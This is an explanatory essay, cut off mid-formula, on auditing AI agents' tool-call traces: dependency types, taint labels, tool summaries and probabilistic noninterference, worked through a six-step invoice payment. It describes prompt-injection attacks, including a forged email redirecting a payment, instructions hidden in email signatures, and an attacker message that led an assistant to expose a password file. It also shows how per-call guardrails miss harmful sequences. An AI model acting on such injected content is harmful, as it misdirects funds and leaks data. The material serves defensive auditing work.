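# Auditing chains of tool calls by AI agents: how to find which steps depend on which

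## What does it mean for one step of an agent's run to depend on another?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading their results and deciding what to do next. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail client, a database, a payment service or a command line. An agent may make hundreds of calls before it finishes. When a run goes wrong or does harm, the cause is often how one call affected a later one. For example, a figure from the wrong document may end up in a payment, or text in a stranger's email may determine who receives a file. Auditing a run therefore largely means working out which steps depended on which. The record of a run usually lists the steps in order but not their dependencies, so an auditor has to reconstruct them.

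### The agent loop and its trace

Most agents run some version of the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

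This loop alternates between model steps and tool steps. A *model step* is one call to the language model, which reads everything so far (its *context*) and produces text or the next tool call. A *tool step* is one call to a tool, including its arguments and result. A *run* is one execution of the agent on a task.

Codex resends the whole history at every model step, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The result of the first tool step therefore stays in the prompt for the rest of the run, and any later call could in principle have drawn on it. A run with n tool steps has n(n−1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step to consider, which is 6 pairs for four steps and 4,950 for a hundred. The harness shortens the history only when it is about to exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once, by replacing it with a shorter version. Bolin calls this process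 compaction. Part of the replacement is an encrypted item that an outside reader cannot open.

The record of a run is its *trace*. In Codex, it holds the name, arguments and identifier of each call, the result under the same identifier, and a reasoning entry with a short readable summary and an encrypted body. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, reports that other systems also log retrieved documents, memory reads and writes, and messages between agents. A trace normally links each call to its own result but doesn't link that result to the later calls that used it.

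Wang and colleagues treat the model's stated reasoning as a self-report, the weakest kind of evidence they distinguish, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored item it never mentions. They also caution that none of the tracing systems they compared is reported to protect its traces from later alteration, so trusting a trace means trusting whoever holds it.

### An invoice in six steps

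In the example used from here on, a user asks an agent to pay the March invoice from Orchard, a supplier, if Orchard is an approved vendor, and to note the payment for the monthly report. The agent does this in four tool steps. A week later, in a new session, it writes the report in two more steps.

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | `read_email`, Orchard's March invoice | amount 4,200, account 7731 |
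| S2 | `lookup_vendor`, Orchard | account 7731, status "approved" |
| S3 | `pay`, 4,200 to account 7731 | payment confirmed |
| S4 | `save_note`, "Orchard, March: 4,200 paid" | note saved |
| *one week later, new session* | | |
| S5 | `read_note` | "Orchard, March: 4,200 paid" |
| S6 | `send_report`, monthly report with a line on Orchard | report sent |

The table omits the model step that precedes each call. A later step *depends* on an earlier one if the earlier step's result contributed to what the later step did or contained. The run contains three kinds of dependency, a classification adapted from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the auditing tool NeuroTaint.

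The amount is the easy case, since the email in S1 gives 4,200 and the agent pays 4,200 in S3. This is an *explicit dependency*, meaning that content from the earlier result appears in the later step. The wording can change. If the monthly report gave the amount as "a little over four thousand", it would still depend explicitly on the email, although a search for the string "4200" would not find it.

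The status "approved" appears nowhere in the payment, but if it had been "suspended", the agent should have paid nothing. An *implicit dependency* like this exists when the earlier result decided whether or how the later step happened, but its content does not appear there. Cai and colleagues define it by comparing the original run with one in which neutral content replaces the earlier result. An implicit dependency exists if the later call then disappears or its arguments change, provided that those arguments contain no fragment of the original result. The vendor lookup as a whole fails that last condition because the account number 7731 is present in both S2 and S3. An auditor therefore has to check each field separately, since the status affects the payment implicitly, while the account number may have been copied into it.

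The note creates the third kind, a *dependency through storage*, in which the link passes through a file, database or memory, possibly between separate sessions. When the agent writes the report, its context contains the text of the note but nothing from the email, the lookup or the payment. To connect S6 to S4, an auditor must match the place where S5 read to the place where S4 wrote, and must also know that nobody overwrote the note during the week. A dependency through storage can also be of either of the other two kinds. Here the note's text goes into the report, but if the agent had only used the note to leave Orchard off a list of unpaid suppliers, the dependency would have been implicit. The 4,200 in the report came originally from the email, so the chain goes back further than the note.

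Other researchers divide dependence differently. Wang and colleagues use one relation for a result that caused a step to happen at all and another for a result that shaped the step's arguments. *ASCon* (2026), which looks for the step responsible for a failure in multi-agent systems, has one category for steps that respond to or revise earlier output and another for steps that set the goal or the constraints. It gives these categories to a language model as instructions for drawing the graph. No single division is the natural one, but the threefold division is useful for auditing because each kind of dependence leaves different evidence: matching content, a change of behaviour on a rerun, or a shared storage location.

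The order of steps in the trace is a poor guide to any of them. S2 comes directly after S1, but the lookup takes the vendor's name from the user's request, and the agent could have made the two calls in the opposite order. S6 comes a week after S1 but uses the amount from it. *CockpitHAT* (2026), which finds the causes of failures in multi-agent vehicle cockpits, measures the distance between two steps by the number of dependency links between them, so that steps far apart in time can be neighbours. *GRADE* (2026) keeps execution order and dependency in separate layers of its graph for a similar reason.

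Presence in the context is a better guide, but it includes too much. If a search returns ten passages and the harness passes them all to the model, the log records ten inputs, though perhaps only one affected the next call. Wang and colleagues call the recorded relation "use" and reserve "depend-on" for inputs whose removal would have changed the step. Among inputs passed in the context, those a step depends on are a subset of those it uses, and no log records which ones they are.

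The account number is hard to trace even in a run of four steps. Both the email and the vendor record give 7731, and the payment's arguments contain only the digits. An auditor who links S3 to both earlier steps may report a dependency that does not exist, a *false alarm*. Linking it to neither guarantees a *miss*, a real dependency that the audit leaves out, since the agent took the number from somewhere. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links web addresses, file paths and similar identifiers only where the value matches uniquely; the same rule applied to account numbers would leave 7731 without a source. Rerunning the agent with one copy of the number deleted does not easily settle the question either. Whether the deleted copy was in the email or the vendor record, the agent can still find the other one, so either test alone could suggest that the deleted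 copy played no part.

Dependencies are easier to find for whoever built the run, because they can tag them during construction, while an auditor of somebody else's agent has no such tags. For example, *SAP* (2026), a method for generating practice conversations in tool use, tags each argument with its source as it constructs the conversation.

### Why checking one call at a time fails

It matters which source 7731 came from because the company maintains its vendor records, whereas anyone can send an email. Suppose the email was forged, the vendor record held account 2286, and the agent copied 7731 from the email instead. The payment call would be identical, character for character, to the one in the run with the genuine email, so a check that uses only S3 must return the same verdict for both.

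*AgentTrust* (2026) reports that most production guardrails, the filters that allow or stop an agent's actions, check each call separately. This is enough for some rules, such as a payment limit, which needs only the amount in the call. But researchers have shown that calls that look harmless one at a time can add up to a harmful sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the problem that per-call rules don't take a run's history into account.

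A check that looked up Orchard's account for itself would expose the forgery, but only by repeating S2 and comparing it with S3, which is already a check on two steps. It also helps only where an independent record exists, and there may be none for the invoice amount. Rules that compare steps are feasible. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026), written for an agent that handles refunds, flags a refund whose amount differs from the authorised maximum by a cent or more. It also flags certain arguments that match nothing in the user's goal or in any earlier successful result. This second rule would catch an invented account number but not the forged one, because 7731 appears in an earlier result, the email.

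Developers write rules that span several events. *ActPlane* (2026) drew 38 rules for coding agents from 15 software repositories, and 18 of them concerned more than one event, such as "run tests before commit". The sample was meant to cover both single-event and multi-event rules, so this proportion does not estimate how common multi-event rules are. The study also found that checks at the tool-call level did not store the state needed to follow such rules.

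Single-call checks also produce false alarms that accumulate over a run. If each of n calls has an independent probability p of a false alarm, the probability that a clean run sets off at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives this formula in its analysis of 114 recorded runs, which averaged about 15 calls. At that length, a check with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per call would flag 14 per cent of clean runs, and one with a rate of 5 per cent would flag 54 per cent. False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

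The same difficulty arises in an agent's source code, before any run. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three tools that contain the same instruction to execute a command. In the first, the command comes straight from the agent's input. The second overwrites that input with a fixed value, which removes the dependency. The third keeps the dependency but first checks the command against a list of allowed commands. A search of the code for dangerous instructions finds all three and cannot distinguish them. Of 22 security-sensitive behaviours that Cui reproduced, 20 had safeguards, one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one was still under disclosure. The set is small and the paper has not been peer reviewed, but as in the invoice example, the risk of an operation depends on both what it does and where its inputs came from.

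### Sources, sinks and labels

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning observed that most access controls restricted direct access to an object but not where its information could go afterwards. A user barred from a secret file might still get its contents from a colleague's program that had permission to read it.

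Her remedy was to attach a security class to every piece of data and to let the classes travel. The model has a combining operation, written ⊕, and a relation →, where A → B means that information of class A may flow into a place of class B. A value computed from inputs of classes A₁ to Aₙ receives the class A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ, and it may enter a place of class B only if

A₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ → B.

In one of Denning's examples, the classes are sets drawn from medical, financial and criminal records. A document that combines medical and financial data has the class {medical, financial}, and its contents may flow only to places whose class includes both. Under mild assumptions, these classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both of them, and ⊕ returns that class.

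In the model, → is transitive (if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C), so a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation in it is secure. Checking one call at a time is therefore enough, provided the data arrive at each step with their classes attached. The ordinary guardrail fails at S3 because 7731 arrives without its class.

Work on agents now calls such a mark a *label*. A label such as "untrusted" or "secret" is attached to data and passed on to whatever is derived from it. A *source* is a step that brings in data the auditor wants to follow, and a *sink* is a step where the arrival of such data matters. Cai and colleagues, who study attacks, count any tool whose result may contain attacker-controlled content as a source, and any tool whose use may affect security as a sink. In the invoice run, S1 is a source, and S3 and S6 are sinks. A company could then forbid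 the use of any account number labeled "email" in a payment. This rule separates the honest run from the forged one, which the call alone could not do, but applying it requires knowing which of the two steps the agent copied the number from.

Sources and sinks are the working vocabulary of *taint analysis*, a technique for ordinary programs. The analyst marks the data that enter at the sources, follows the marks through each operation, and reports any that reach a sink. TaintDroid, a well-known tracker for Android phones, follows values in this way as a program moves them about. Copying and arithmetic present little difficulty. Decisions are harder, and Denning's paper already treats them separately. Take the statement

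if a = 0 then b := c.

When the assignment takes place, there is an explicit flow from c to b. There is also an implicit flow from a to b, whether or not the assignment takes place, because the final value of b can reveal something about a. If a is the vendor's status, c the amount and b the payment, the statement describes the invoice example. If the status were "suspended", the trace would contain no payment, and that absence would depend on S2 as much as the payment does. An audit that works backwards from the calls in the trace would miss this dependence.

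Researchers found early answers to this question for ordinary programs. Denning describes a design by Fenton, the Data Mark Machine, which gives a class to the program's current position as well as to its data. When the program enters a branch that depends on a value a, the machine adds the class of a to the position's class, and everything the program writes inside the branch must satisfy the flow rule with that class included. When the program leaves the branch, the machine restores the old class. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* moved the checking into the compiler, with a procedure that can prove that a program's nonconfidential results do not depend on its confidential inputs. Both methods rely on code that spells out every assignment and branch. An agent's tools are code of this kind, and an engineer can summarise what each one reads, changes and passes on. But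 every path from one tool step to the next runs through a model step, where no line of code corresponds to "if the status is approved".

### What auditors want from a dependency

An auditor may use a trace to find the cause of a known error. If Orchard complains that it received the wrong sum, for example, the auditor traces back from S3 to the email, where the amount entered the run. A few false alarms do little harm here beyond adding some reading time. *CockpitHAT* and *ASCon* both serve this purpose.

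The walk can also go forwards. If the email turns out to be a forgery, the company needs to know everything its contents affected: the payment, the note, and a report sent a week later in a different session. Here, missing a dependency is the worse mistake, because the report would stay uncorrected. An auditor can use the same forward walk to check whether confidential data left the company.

To verify a claim in the final output, an auditor must also check what supports it. The report's statement that Orchard's invoice is paid depends on the note, but the agent wrote that note itself. The claim's support is the confirmation that the payment service returned in S3. Wang and colleagues stress this distinction between influence and support, since a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it. If S3 had returned an error and the agent had written "paid" anyway, the chain from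 S4 to S6 would look the same. An auditor who correctly traced the claim to the note would still have to notice that the note was wrong.

### Auditing a finished run and blocking a call

All of this can be done after a run has ended or during it. A system that blocks calls has to rule on S3 before the payment is made, when only S1 and S2 have happened, and a false alarm stops a legitimate payment. It also has to be quick, but *AgentTrust* points out that a typical session with a coding agent grows beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), which makes it costly to reassess the whole context at every step.

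Some checks give the same result whether they are applied during an agent's run or afterward. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) ran one check over 2,975 tool calls in 1,134 traces, first on the completed traces and then in a simulation of live checking, and got the same decision on every call. The decisions matched because the check always gives the same decision for the same call and the same stored snapshot of the surrounding data. It also takes less than a millisecond. A check that calls a second language model or has to rerun the agent is harder to use live.

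An auditor of a finished run has more time and more evidence, including the steps after the payment, but cannot stop the payment or recover what the harness failed to preserve. Wang and colleagues conclude that finer logging, down to single words, would not reveal dependencies, because a log records only what happened, and finding a dependency requires knowing what would have happened if an earlier step had been different. They recommend that anyone who expects to be audited log at the level of steps and spend the rest of the budget on being able to *replay* a run, which means restarting the agent from a chosen point with an earlier step changed or left as it was.

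## How can the effects of each tool be summarised, and how do the summaries combine?

A tool such as `lookup_vendor` is ordinary code, so an engineer can work out its effects once and reuse the answer in every audit. Program analysts have long done the same for procedures, the named blocks of code that other code calls. A *procedure summary* briefly describes which of a procedure's inputs reach which of its outputs, and what stored data the procedure reads or changes. With the summary, an analyst can study the calling code without rereading the procedure's body.

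### What a summary contains and how two of them combine

*Interactive Abstract Interpretation with Demanded Summarization* (Stein, Chang and Sridharan) gives a small example of how stored results can save work. A main program calls a procedure p with a = 3, and p sets x to 5 − 2a, so x is −1. The call is then edited to pass 5 instead. An analyser that stores results by call site has to analyse p again, even though p itself hasn't changed. If it stores them by the program's state on entry to p, it keeps all its earlier results and adds one new one, x = −5 for a = 5. Each stored result is a partial summary, valid only for the entry states it covers.

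Tools need partial summaries too. For example, if the company has enough money in its bank account, `pay` transfers the amount and returns a confirmation. Otherwise, it changes nothing and returns an error.

For tracing dependencies, a summary can be a set R of pairs (i, o), where each pair means that input i can affect output o. Inputs and outputs here include stored data as well as arguments and results. A pair (v, v) stands for a stored item v that the procedure leaves alone. When one procedure runs after another and the outputs of the first are the inputs of the second, their summaries combine into

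R₁ ; R₂ = { (i, o) : there is an m with (i, m) ∈ R₁ and (m, o) ∈ R₂ }.

If the first procedure copies an email into a file and the second prints the file, the combined summary links the email to the printout. The combined summary is also a set of pairs, so an analyst can add further steps in the same way. Besides the summaries, the analyst needs the calling code to see which output of the first procedure becomes which argument of the second.

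### Summaries for code that nobody can inspect

Analysts also write summaries for code that they can't read or that would take too long to analyse. *FlowDroid* (Arzt, Rasthofer and colleagues, 2014) is a taint analysis that examines Android apps without running them and looks for leaks, such as a password that ends up in a text message. When FlowDroid reaches a call, it applies a summary if it has one. If not, it follows the data into the procedure's body and stores a summary when it reaches the exit. It tracks the fields of an object separately, so it can mark the password in a user record without marking the name. An auditor of the invoice run likewise needs to track a vendor's account number separately from the vendor's status.

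Every app also calls Android's own library, which is so large that analysing it takes a lot of time and memory and can make the results less precise. Arzt and colleagues therefore wrote "shortcut rules" for common library operations. For example, adding a marked element to a set marks the whole set. FlowDroid fully analyses a library call only if no rule covers it.

Some of the procedures are written in C or another language that FlowDroid cannot read. FlowDroid again uses handwritten rules for the most common of these. For the rest, it uses a default rule: if any input is marked, all the call's arguments and its return value become marked. The FlowDroid paper describes this default as "neither entirely sound nor maximally precise" but probably the best practical choice for a black box. The default produces false alarms when the procedure ignores the marked input. It can also miss dependencies,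 because it doesn't track data that the procedure puts anywhere other than its arguments and return value.

FlowDroid's developers tested it on 39 small apps that they had written for the purpose. It found 93 per cent of the leaks, and 86 per cent of its reports were correct. A commercial tool, IBM's AppScan Source, found about half of the leaks. The test left out implicit flows, which FlowDroid does not try to follow, so the figures cover only the easier kind of dependency.

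Writing library rules by hand is slow, and the library changes with each version of Android. *StubDroid* (2016) automated the work by deriving summaries from the library's compiled code. With these summaries, FlowDroid analysed apps in seconds, whereas most analyses that included the whole library would have exceeded a 30-minute limit. The derived summaries also gave more precise results than the hand-written ones. According to *StubDroid*'s project page at Paderborn University, analyses of running programs also need summaries, because the analyst usually can't modify the library to track data inside it. Similarly, an auditor usually can't modify a payment service on somebody else's server and, unlike the analyst, doesn't have its compiled code.

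### Summaries for the invoice run

An engineer at the company might summarise the six tools in the invoice example like this. The "reads" column lists only stored data, because every tool also reads its own arguments.

| Tool | Reads | Changes | Returns | Reversible? | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | mailbox | nothing | text with amount and account | nothing to reverse | untrusted |
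| `lookup_vendor` | vendor records | nothing | account and status | nothing to reverse | trusted |
| `pay` | company's bank account | both bank accounts | confirmation or error | only if the payee cooperates | trusted |
| `save_note` | nothing | note store | "saved" or error | yes | trusted |
| `read_note` | note store | nothing | text of the note | nothing to reverse | the label stored with the note |
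| `send_report` | nothing | recipients' mailboxes | "sent" or error | no | trusted |

The label for `read_note` has to be whatever label the text had when the agent saved it, so `save_note` must store the label along with the text. If the note store has no place for labels, the agent can save an untrusted account number one week and read it back the next with nothing to mark it as untrusted.

The summaries of S4 and S5 combine without difficulty. `save_note` links its text to the note store, and `read_note` links the note store to its result:

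{(text, note)} ; {(note, result)} = {(text, result)}.

So the text that the agent saved in S4 reaches the result of S5, provided that nobody overwrote the note in between. Of the 15 pairs of steps in the run, eight span the two sessions, which were a week apart. The table shows that only one of these pairs, S4 and S5, can be directly linked, because no other step in the first session changed anything that `read_note` or `send_report` reads.

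The other seven pairs lie within a single session, and the table is much less useful for them. S3, for example, needs an amount and an account number. If an ordinary program had made the payment, it would contain a line such as `pay(email.amount, vendor.account)`. An analyst could see from that line that the account number came from the vendor record, and combine the summaries accordingly. In the agent's run, a model step between S2 and S3 takes the place of that line, and the table has no row for it. The table also has no row for the model steps between S1 and S3, S3 and S4, and S5 and S6.

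The engineer could fill the gap with FlowDroid's default for black boxes, treating everything in the context as affecting everything in the next call, but that would link the payment to both copies of 7731. A more precise row for the model step is much harder to write than one for a tool, for reasons given in a separate section.

### Labels in the tool's own description

The tool's provider is the obvious candidate to supply the table. Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which a tool provider runs a server that declares its tools, and the agent's software calls them through that server. A declaration could include a summary of the tool's effects. However, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that MCP currently offers only minimal, optional annotations and advises the agent's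 side to treat tools as untrusted, so nobody can rely on finding labels in the declarations.

One proposal would require three labels for each tool: its capability (such as read-only, read-write or execute), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. Providers could add further labels, and a label's value may be "unsure". A rule could then block any flow of private data to a tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user when the label for personal information is "unsure".

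Labels are of little use until someone decides which flows to forbid. To decide this, Doshi and colleagues use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk engineering that looks for hazards in the interaction of parts that each work correctly. Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the appointment as the reason. There is no attacker, and all three tools work as intended.

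The developer first lists what each affected person values, here the user and the other attendees, and turns each value into a possible loss. Privacy, for example, becomes a leak of private information. The developer then finds what the agent could do to cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to prevent, and turns the resulting requirements into rules precise enough for software to check. For the calendar agent, each email must exclude data private to its recipient, and derived information must be at least as private as its source. An email to every attendee must also directly follow each update. The system blocks some flows, requires others, allows some without asking, and refers the doubtful ones to the user.

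The rules have so far been checked only in a formal description of the calendar agent, without a language model. Doshi and colleagues wrote the description in Alloy, a logical modelling language whose analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that put private data in an external email. With the rules it found none, and harmless sequences such as moving a meeting and notifying people remained possible. Every message in the description carries its labels from the start, so the check assumes that an email a model has just written is correctly labelled, which is the hardest thing to achieve in practice. The options Doshi and colleagues give for a real agent reflect this difficulty. The strictest is to forbid any email after the agent has listed events, and a milder one is to remove unrelated events from the context before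 the model writes, so neither requires working out what the model used.

Compulsory labels must also be accurate. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on tools it built itself, but expect an open market to need trusted vendors or some form of certification. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) ranks five kinds of input to an agent by trustworthiness and puts tool descriptions last, below even the output of untrusted tools, because a malicious server can alter them. By that ranking, an auditor would have to check any summary that comes with a tool.

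### Summaries from the agent's source code

An auditor who has the agent's source code can derive part of the table from it before any run. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on frameworks, which are software libraries that supply the agent loop and let a developer fill in the tools, instructions and memory. This is difficult because the important connections don't look like connections in the code. A developer gives an agent its tools by writing something like `tools=[send_email]`, and the agent may later call `send_email` even though no line of the program calls it.

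Their analyser, AgentFlow, recognises 143 such constructs from five frameworks. It finds them in the code, traces each name back to its definition, and builds a graph of agents, instructions, models, tools, memory stores and approval rules. The edges show which parts belong together, which part can hand control to which, and where data can flow. For instance, if one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, the graph has a path from the first agent to the second.

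AgentFlow cannot predict what the model will do, so it includes everything the program permits. Data can flow from any tool's result to the agent and from the agent to any tool's arguments. For the invoice agent, that gives a path from each of the six tools to each of the others, 30 in all. The graph can show whether the email could ever affect a payment, but determining whether it did so on a particular day requires the record of that run.

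Wang, Hou and colleagues used the graph to look for agents whose instructions or input could steer a dangerous tool. AgentFlow reports a finding when a prompt can influence the agent, the agent can call the tool, and the agent's data can enter the tool's arguments. They ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it reported 4,357 findings in 238 of them, taking a median of 14 seconds per project. Two of the researchers then checked 100 findings by hand and judged 73 to be real risks.

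In 25 of the other 27 cases, the path through the graph was valid but the description of the tool at the end of it was wrong. Thirteen of these tools could read files but not write or delete them, seven ran read-only database queries, and five were restricted calculators that AgentFlow had misclassified as general code execution. So the path was right in 98 of the 100 cases, and nearly all the false alarms came from inaccurate tool summaries.

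In a further check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, AgentFlow turned out to have missed risks in nine. Most of these misses came from custom code that used none of the known constructs. This 9% is the rate among unflagged agents, not the share of all real risks that AgentFlow misses.

### Working out which tool can feed which

The tools' interfaces contain some of the same information. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) starts from tools that could do serious damage, such as one that passes its input to a command line, and works backwards to the tools that could supply that input. It links two tools if a field that the first returns fits a parameter of the second. For example, a search tool that returns a `url`, alone or inside a larger object, can feed a download tool that takes one. It also links two tools if the first can write to a file or database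 and the second can read or execute what is there.

These rules produce many links that make no practical sense, because many tools take text and return text. For example, the rules link a tool that summarises a document to one that creates a database index. The researchers therefore use a language model to check whether an agent would plausibly use each chain for a real task, and drop the chains that fail.

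The method extracted 2,388 chains from 20 open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Wu and colleagues checked ten chains from each application against the tools' code. In this sample, 714 of the 740 links were correct (96.5 per cent), and 183 of the 200 chains were correct throughout (91.5 per cent). If every link had the same 3.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a chain of ten links would be correct throughout only about 70 per cent of the time.

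Nobody counted the real chains that the method missed. This gap is significant because the model's filter removes whatever looks implausible, and an attacker may well choose a sequence of tools that no ordinary user would need. The method also wouldn't show whether 7731 came from `read_email` or `lookup_vendor`, since both return an account number that fits `pay`.

### Where tool summaries go wrong

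Some tools have no useful fixed summary. A tool that runs shell commands can read or change almost anything on the machine, and an accurate row in the table would have to include all of those effects. The natural remedy is to write a partial summary for each kind of argument, so that a command to list files counts as a read and a command to delete them counts as an irreversible change. Most of AgentFlow's false alarms were of a type this would fix, because whether a database tool is harmless or dangerous depends on the query it receives.

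It works less well when the argument only points to something else. Suppose an agent saves a script to a file and later runs the file. The second call contains only a file name, but its effects depend on what the earlier step wrote. To summarise the call, an auditor first has to follow the dependency through the file to that earlier step, and then analyse the script.

Hidden state causes a different problem. The table correctly lists the vendor records among the things `lookup_vendor` reads, but if a colleague edited those records an hour before the run, the trace would not show it. Other tools keep caches or counters that are missing from their descriptions. Timing can also matter. FlowDroid treats parallel parts of a program as running one after another in some order, which Arzt and colleagues admit is not safe in general. The same problem arises when an agent calls two tools at once and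 one reads what the other is writing.

Summaries also go out of date. Stein and colleagues report that the program analyser Infer had subtle bugs when it reused old summaries after a code change, because it did not always discard every result that depended on the changed code. Their method records which summaries depend on which, and they prove that its results after an edit match those of a fresh analysis. The method needs access to the edit, however. The operator of a remote tool can change the tool's behaviour without changing its description, and then nothing prompts the auditor to discard the old summary. AgentFlow has a milder version of the problem, since its list of constructs must be updated whenever a framework changes.

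The summaries should also cover errors and refusals. Chinaei points out that a blocked call can still influence what the agent does next, even though it returns no data that an ordinary data-flow graph could track.

### Who should write them

A person who knows the business can add facts to a summary that are not in the code. No analysis of `pay` would reveal that a transfer to a supplier is hard to get back, or that the company regards its vendor records as reliable. Writing this down is a small job for six tools but a much larger one for the 998 tools in the ChainFuzzer study. Doshi and colleagues list the effort of manual labelling as one of the main obstacles to controlling information flow in agents.

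Automatic inference can summarise large numbers of tools, and the StubDroid results suggest that it can be more accurate than people at the narrow task of finding which inputs reach which outputs. However, it needs the tools' code, and it cannot supply labels that depend on what the data mean to the company.

For many remote tools, the only option is to have a language model draft the summary, because it can work from the tool's description alone. There is little evidence that such summaries are accurate. Wu and colleagues measured the precision of their rules and the model's filter together, so their figures don't isolate the model's contribution. A false description also tends to produce a false summary, and a malicious provider has an incentive to write a false description.

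A mistake in a tool's summary affects the audit of every run that uses the tool. If the summary is too broad, the auditor sees the same false alarm repeatedly and will probably correct the summary. If it is too narrow, a dependency is missing from every audit, and nothing in the results shows the omission. It therefore seems sensible to give any unexamined tool a broad default summary, including possible changes to whatever storage the tool can reach, and to narrow it only on evidence from the code or from tests. Writing summaries by hand is most worthwhile for the few tools that move money, delete data or send data outside the company.

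## Why can the model's own step not be summarised like ordinary code?

The table of tool summaries for the invoice run has no row for the model step before S3, although that step set the amount and the account and determined whether to pay. Such a row would list which parts of the context can affect which parts of the next call. It is hard to write because there is no program text to analyse, the same context can lead to different calls, and which inputs matter depends on what they contain.

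### The three obstacles

An engineer summarises `lookup_vendor` by following its inputs through its code. A language model runs on code too, but that code performs the same kind of arithmetic on every prompt. What the model does with an invoice depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read a rule such as "pay only if the status is approved" from them. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how two established code analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, lose every data flow that passes through a model call. The data leave the program as text in a prompt and come back as prose, a database query or a tool call, with no source code in between for the analysers to follow.

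A model's output can vary because the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes the software always take the most probable token, which should remove the randomness but often doesn't. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last binary digit can swap their ranking, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), and the rest of the output may then differ.

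*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this variation across several processors, batch sizes, prompts and models. It was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The variation would therefore rarely flip a clear-cut decision to pay, but it might flip a doubtful one. Operators can remove the batching effect with specially written software, but an auditor can't do this for a model that someone else hosts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that the provider may also replace the model without changing its name, so a rerun a month later could test a different model.

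Even a perfectly repeatable model would pose a separate problem, because which inputs affect its output depends on what they say. If the vendor is suspended, for example, the amount in the email no longer matters. An email signature with a name and a phone number should have no effect, but one that contains an instruction to the agent might determine the payment. The surrounding prompt also matters. Xu and colleagues reproduced a vulnerability in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, in which an attacker's message led the model to issue a command that exposed a password file. After the developers patched the software around the model, the model refused.

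Partial summaries don't help with the model's own step, although they deal with this problem in a tool such as `pay`. Nobody knows how to divide all possible emails into cases that the model treats alike, so a summary that is true of one model step may be false of the next.

### Dependence as a change in probabilities

Random variation can at least be built into the definition. Let P(o | x, y) be the probability that a model step produces output o when x is the input in question and y is everything else in the context. The input has no influence on the output if

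P(o | x, y) = P(o | x′, y)

for every output o, every pair of values x and x′, and every y. This condition is called *probabilistic noninterference*. It compares whole distributions, so two runs that happen to differ do not violate it, and two runs that happen to agree do not establish it.

Suppose that the agent pays with probability 0.97 if the vendor is approved and 0.02 if the vendor is suspended. Suppose also that, with the vendor approved, a change to the email signature moves the probability from 0.97 to 0.96. (The figures are invented.) The usual measure of the gap between two distributions μ and ν is their statistical distance,

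Δ(μ, ν) = ½ Σ |μ(o) − ν(o)|,

with the sum taken over all outputs. If the only outcomes are paying and not paying, the distance is 0.95 for the status and 0.01 for the signature. Noninterference requires a distance of exactly zero, so by this test the payment depends on both.

An auditor who applied the strict definition would link each call to nearly everything the model had seen. Models of the usual design, called transformers, pass information between positions in the text by a mechanism called attention. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that attention draws on every input at least a little. Almost any change to the context will therefore shift some probability by some amount.

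Distances below some threshold could be ignored, but the right threshold depends on the purpose. An auditor asking why the agent paid Orchard in March can ignore the signature. If the company handles 10,000 such invoices, the same 0.01 amounts to about 100 payments. Detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would also take roughly 5,300 reruns of each version. *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring the size of each flow through a model and leaving the acceptable limit to a policy.

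### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Noninterference is still a useful guarantee about a whole agent, because the software around the model can enforce it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program written in it. A program can send a prompt to a model and run the response as code. It can also copy the conversation for a side task and then discard the copy, or clear the conversation.

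Every value in the language has a label, and the conversation has the combined label of everything sent to it. A response and anything its code computes get the label of the whole conversation.

The theorem concerns an observer who can see only values with certain labels, for example only trusted ones. Take two starting states that differ only in data the observer can't see. The two distributions over what the observer does see must then be *compatible*, which means that some single distribution ω, with total probability of at most 1, is at least as large as both of them at every outcome. If both programs always finish, compatibility forces the distributions to be equal. If they sometimes fail to finish, the gap is limited to

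Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

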